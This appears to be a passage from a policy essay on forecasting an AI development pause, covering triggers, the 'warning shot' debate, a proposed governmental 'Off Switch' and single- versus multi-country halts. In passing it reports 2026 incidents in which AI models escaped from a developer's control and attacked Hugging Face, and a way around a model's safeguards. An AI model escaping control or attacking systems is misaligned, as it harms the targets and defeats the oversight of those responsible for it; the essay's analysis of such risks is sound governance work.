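The president can also block a popular policy. Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Just under half thought competing with China should be a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. But if he vetoed a moratorium, Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses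 to override the veto.

### What a forecast of a pause has to specify

A forecast of "an AI pause" by some date is of little use unless the question defines the pause. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in July 2026 would satisfy a loose definition, but the six-month halt by every leading developer that the 2023 open letter requested has never happened. A useful question would specify the companies or countries, the activity they must stop, the minimum length and the evidence that would settle it.

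It would also need to separate the triggers. The chance that a given event leads to a pause is different from the chance that the next pause will follow that kind of event, because some events are much more common. Suppose developers see 20 alarming test results a year, each with a 5% chance of leading to a pause, and two serious incidents, each with a 40% chance. If the chances are independent:

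- the probability of at least one pause after a test result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%
- the probability of at least one pause after an incident is 1 − 0.60^2, also 64%

In this invented example, each incident is eight times as likely as each test result to cause a pause, yet a pause of either kind is equally likely over the year. A single overall probability would hide the same difference in a real forecast. Forecasters could instead give separate probabilities for a pause within, say, 90 days of an incident with an outside victim and within 90 days of a test that crosses a stated danger threshold. Neither would cover a pause that began because of general fear, as in 1974.

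### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Some people who want strict limits on AI expect to get them only after a limited disaster shows the danger. They reason that governments seldom make large sacrifices to prevent a harm nobody has seen, but can act quickly once there are victims.

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argues against relying on a disaster to bring about a pause. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause. She thinks that hoping for a disaster is callous and that a disaster might achieve nothing. In her example, an AI system that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. Hospitals blame a power cut or a faulty update, one victim's family publicly asks whether it was sabotage, and much of the public has moved on before investigators find the real cause. Even those who accept the finding disagree about what to do.

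An event works as a warning, in her account, only if three conditions hold:

- people already know that such an event would confirm the danger
- they recognise it quickly when it happens
- it points to an obvious next step

All three depend on what people have learned beforehand, so Elmore concludes that campaigners need to do the same work whether or not a warning shot is coming.

A commenter on her post added an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. A near miss by definition does little damage, so anyone who doubts the danger can treat it as a minor bug and patch it. Each near miss can then make people more relaxed about the next one.

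Stefan Torges, another commenter, gave the best reply. He pointed to political science research suggesting that shocks open short periods in which large policy changes become possible, much like Kingdon's policy windows. He noted that ChatGPT's release set off a flurry of policymaking, though little of it lasted. Torges and Elmore agree that people need to prepare for such moments, but they disagree about how much preparation can achieve without a shock and how much a shock adds once people have prepared.

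Alarm can also lead a government to speed up a technology instead of pausing it. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States responded by spending much more on science and rockets. An AI incident could similarly persuade a government that it needs more powerful systems before its rivals have them.

The most serious objection to waiting is that the first convincing event might be the catastrophe. Suppose each serious failure independently has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. A government that acts after one smaller failure has taken a 10% risk, and one that waits for three has taken a 27% risk (1 − 0.9^3). If models grow more capable between failures, later failures are probably more dangerous, which would make the total risk higher.

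The events of 2026 show that governments can act before there is visible harm. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 on the day that officials heard about a way around its safeguards, though there was no known victim. But the order only stopped the use of finished models, for 18 days, and did not restrict training. Governments may still need visible harm before they halt development itself, and none halted it in 2026, even after the attack on Hugging Face.

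Gwern's argument fits the 2026 record well. Earlier escapes had led to no known pause in training. After the July attack, OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed, then had another escape in September. But the second pause was broader than the first, so the company did not simply grow used to the problem.

The confusion Elmore feared only partly occurred. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know whose models had attacked it, but OpenAI identified them five days later. The public might have waited much longer if the developer had kept poor records or stayed silent. Her third condition explains more of what followed, because people did not agree on an obvious next step. Companies repaired their security, employees asked for tools for slowing down later, and members of Congress proposed several different laws.

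There is little evidence that the attack itself sped up the race with China, although worry about that race helped prevent a slowdown. The record cannot be used to test whether a warning would come too late. If the first serious failure had been catastrophic, nobody would be left to learn from it, or at least nobody able to do so calmly, so the survival of everyone involved is weak evidence about the odds of catastrophe.

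In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand, including ways to monitor the specialised chips used in training. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. A government could build the Off Switch now, before there is agreement on a pause, and use it only if enough people later wanted a halt.

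This proposal would meet one of Elmore's conditions, since everyone would know the next step. It would also let a government act during a short period of alarm, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could in 1979 because it already controlled licences. Its weakness is political, because anyone who opposes a halt has reason to oppose the means of imposing one. A government may therefore need some alarm before it will build the switch.

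### One company, one country or several

Another pause by a single company is likely after either kind of trigger. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at least four times between late July and late September 2026. Three of these pauses followed incidents, and the Astra halt followed a test result. A company's managers see both kinds of evidence before outsiders do and can stop without anyone else's agreement. They can also restart whenever they are satisfied, so these pauses will probably stay short unless a fault is hard to fix.

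Which kind of pause a single country is more likely to impose depends on what its government would stop. A government is more likely to hold back a release because of a test result than because of an accident, since officials can examine a finished model before most customers have it. A test result held back Fable 5 in June. If Congress required approval for every release, as the MONITOR Act would, halts based on test results could become routine and draw little public notice.

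A national halt to training is harder to get. It would stop several companies at once, including some that had no failure of their own, and in the United States it would have to overcome the president's objection about China. An incident with many identifiable victims seems more likely to bring one about than another test. How the harm occurred might also matter. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves. An attack by criminals using AI could therefore anger people more than an AI escaping from a laboratory, but it could also lead to tighter controls on customers while training continued.

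A pause by several countries is the least likely of the three. Five conditions have helped countries reach agreements after a shock. An AI incident could supply an identifiable cause and harm that crosses borders, but it could not by itself supply a trusted international body or a workable way to verify that training had stopped. If one country's company caused the incident, other governments might treat it as that country's problem, as they did with Three Mile Island.

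Governments could agree to a pause before any disaster if each leading AI power came to fear losing control of its own systems more than falling behind. Test results might persuade them if experts from rival countries could repeat the tests. But developers now run many of the most important tests on unreleased models that foreign governments cannot examine, so a pause is more likely to follow an incident that people in several countries can see for themselves.
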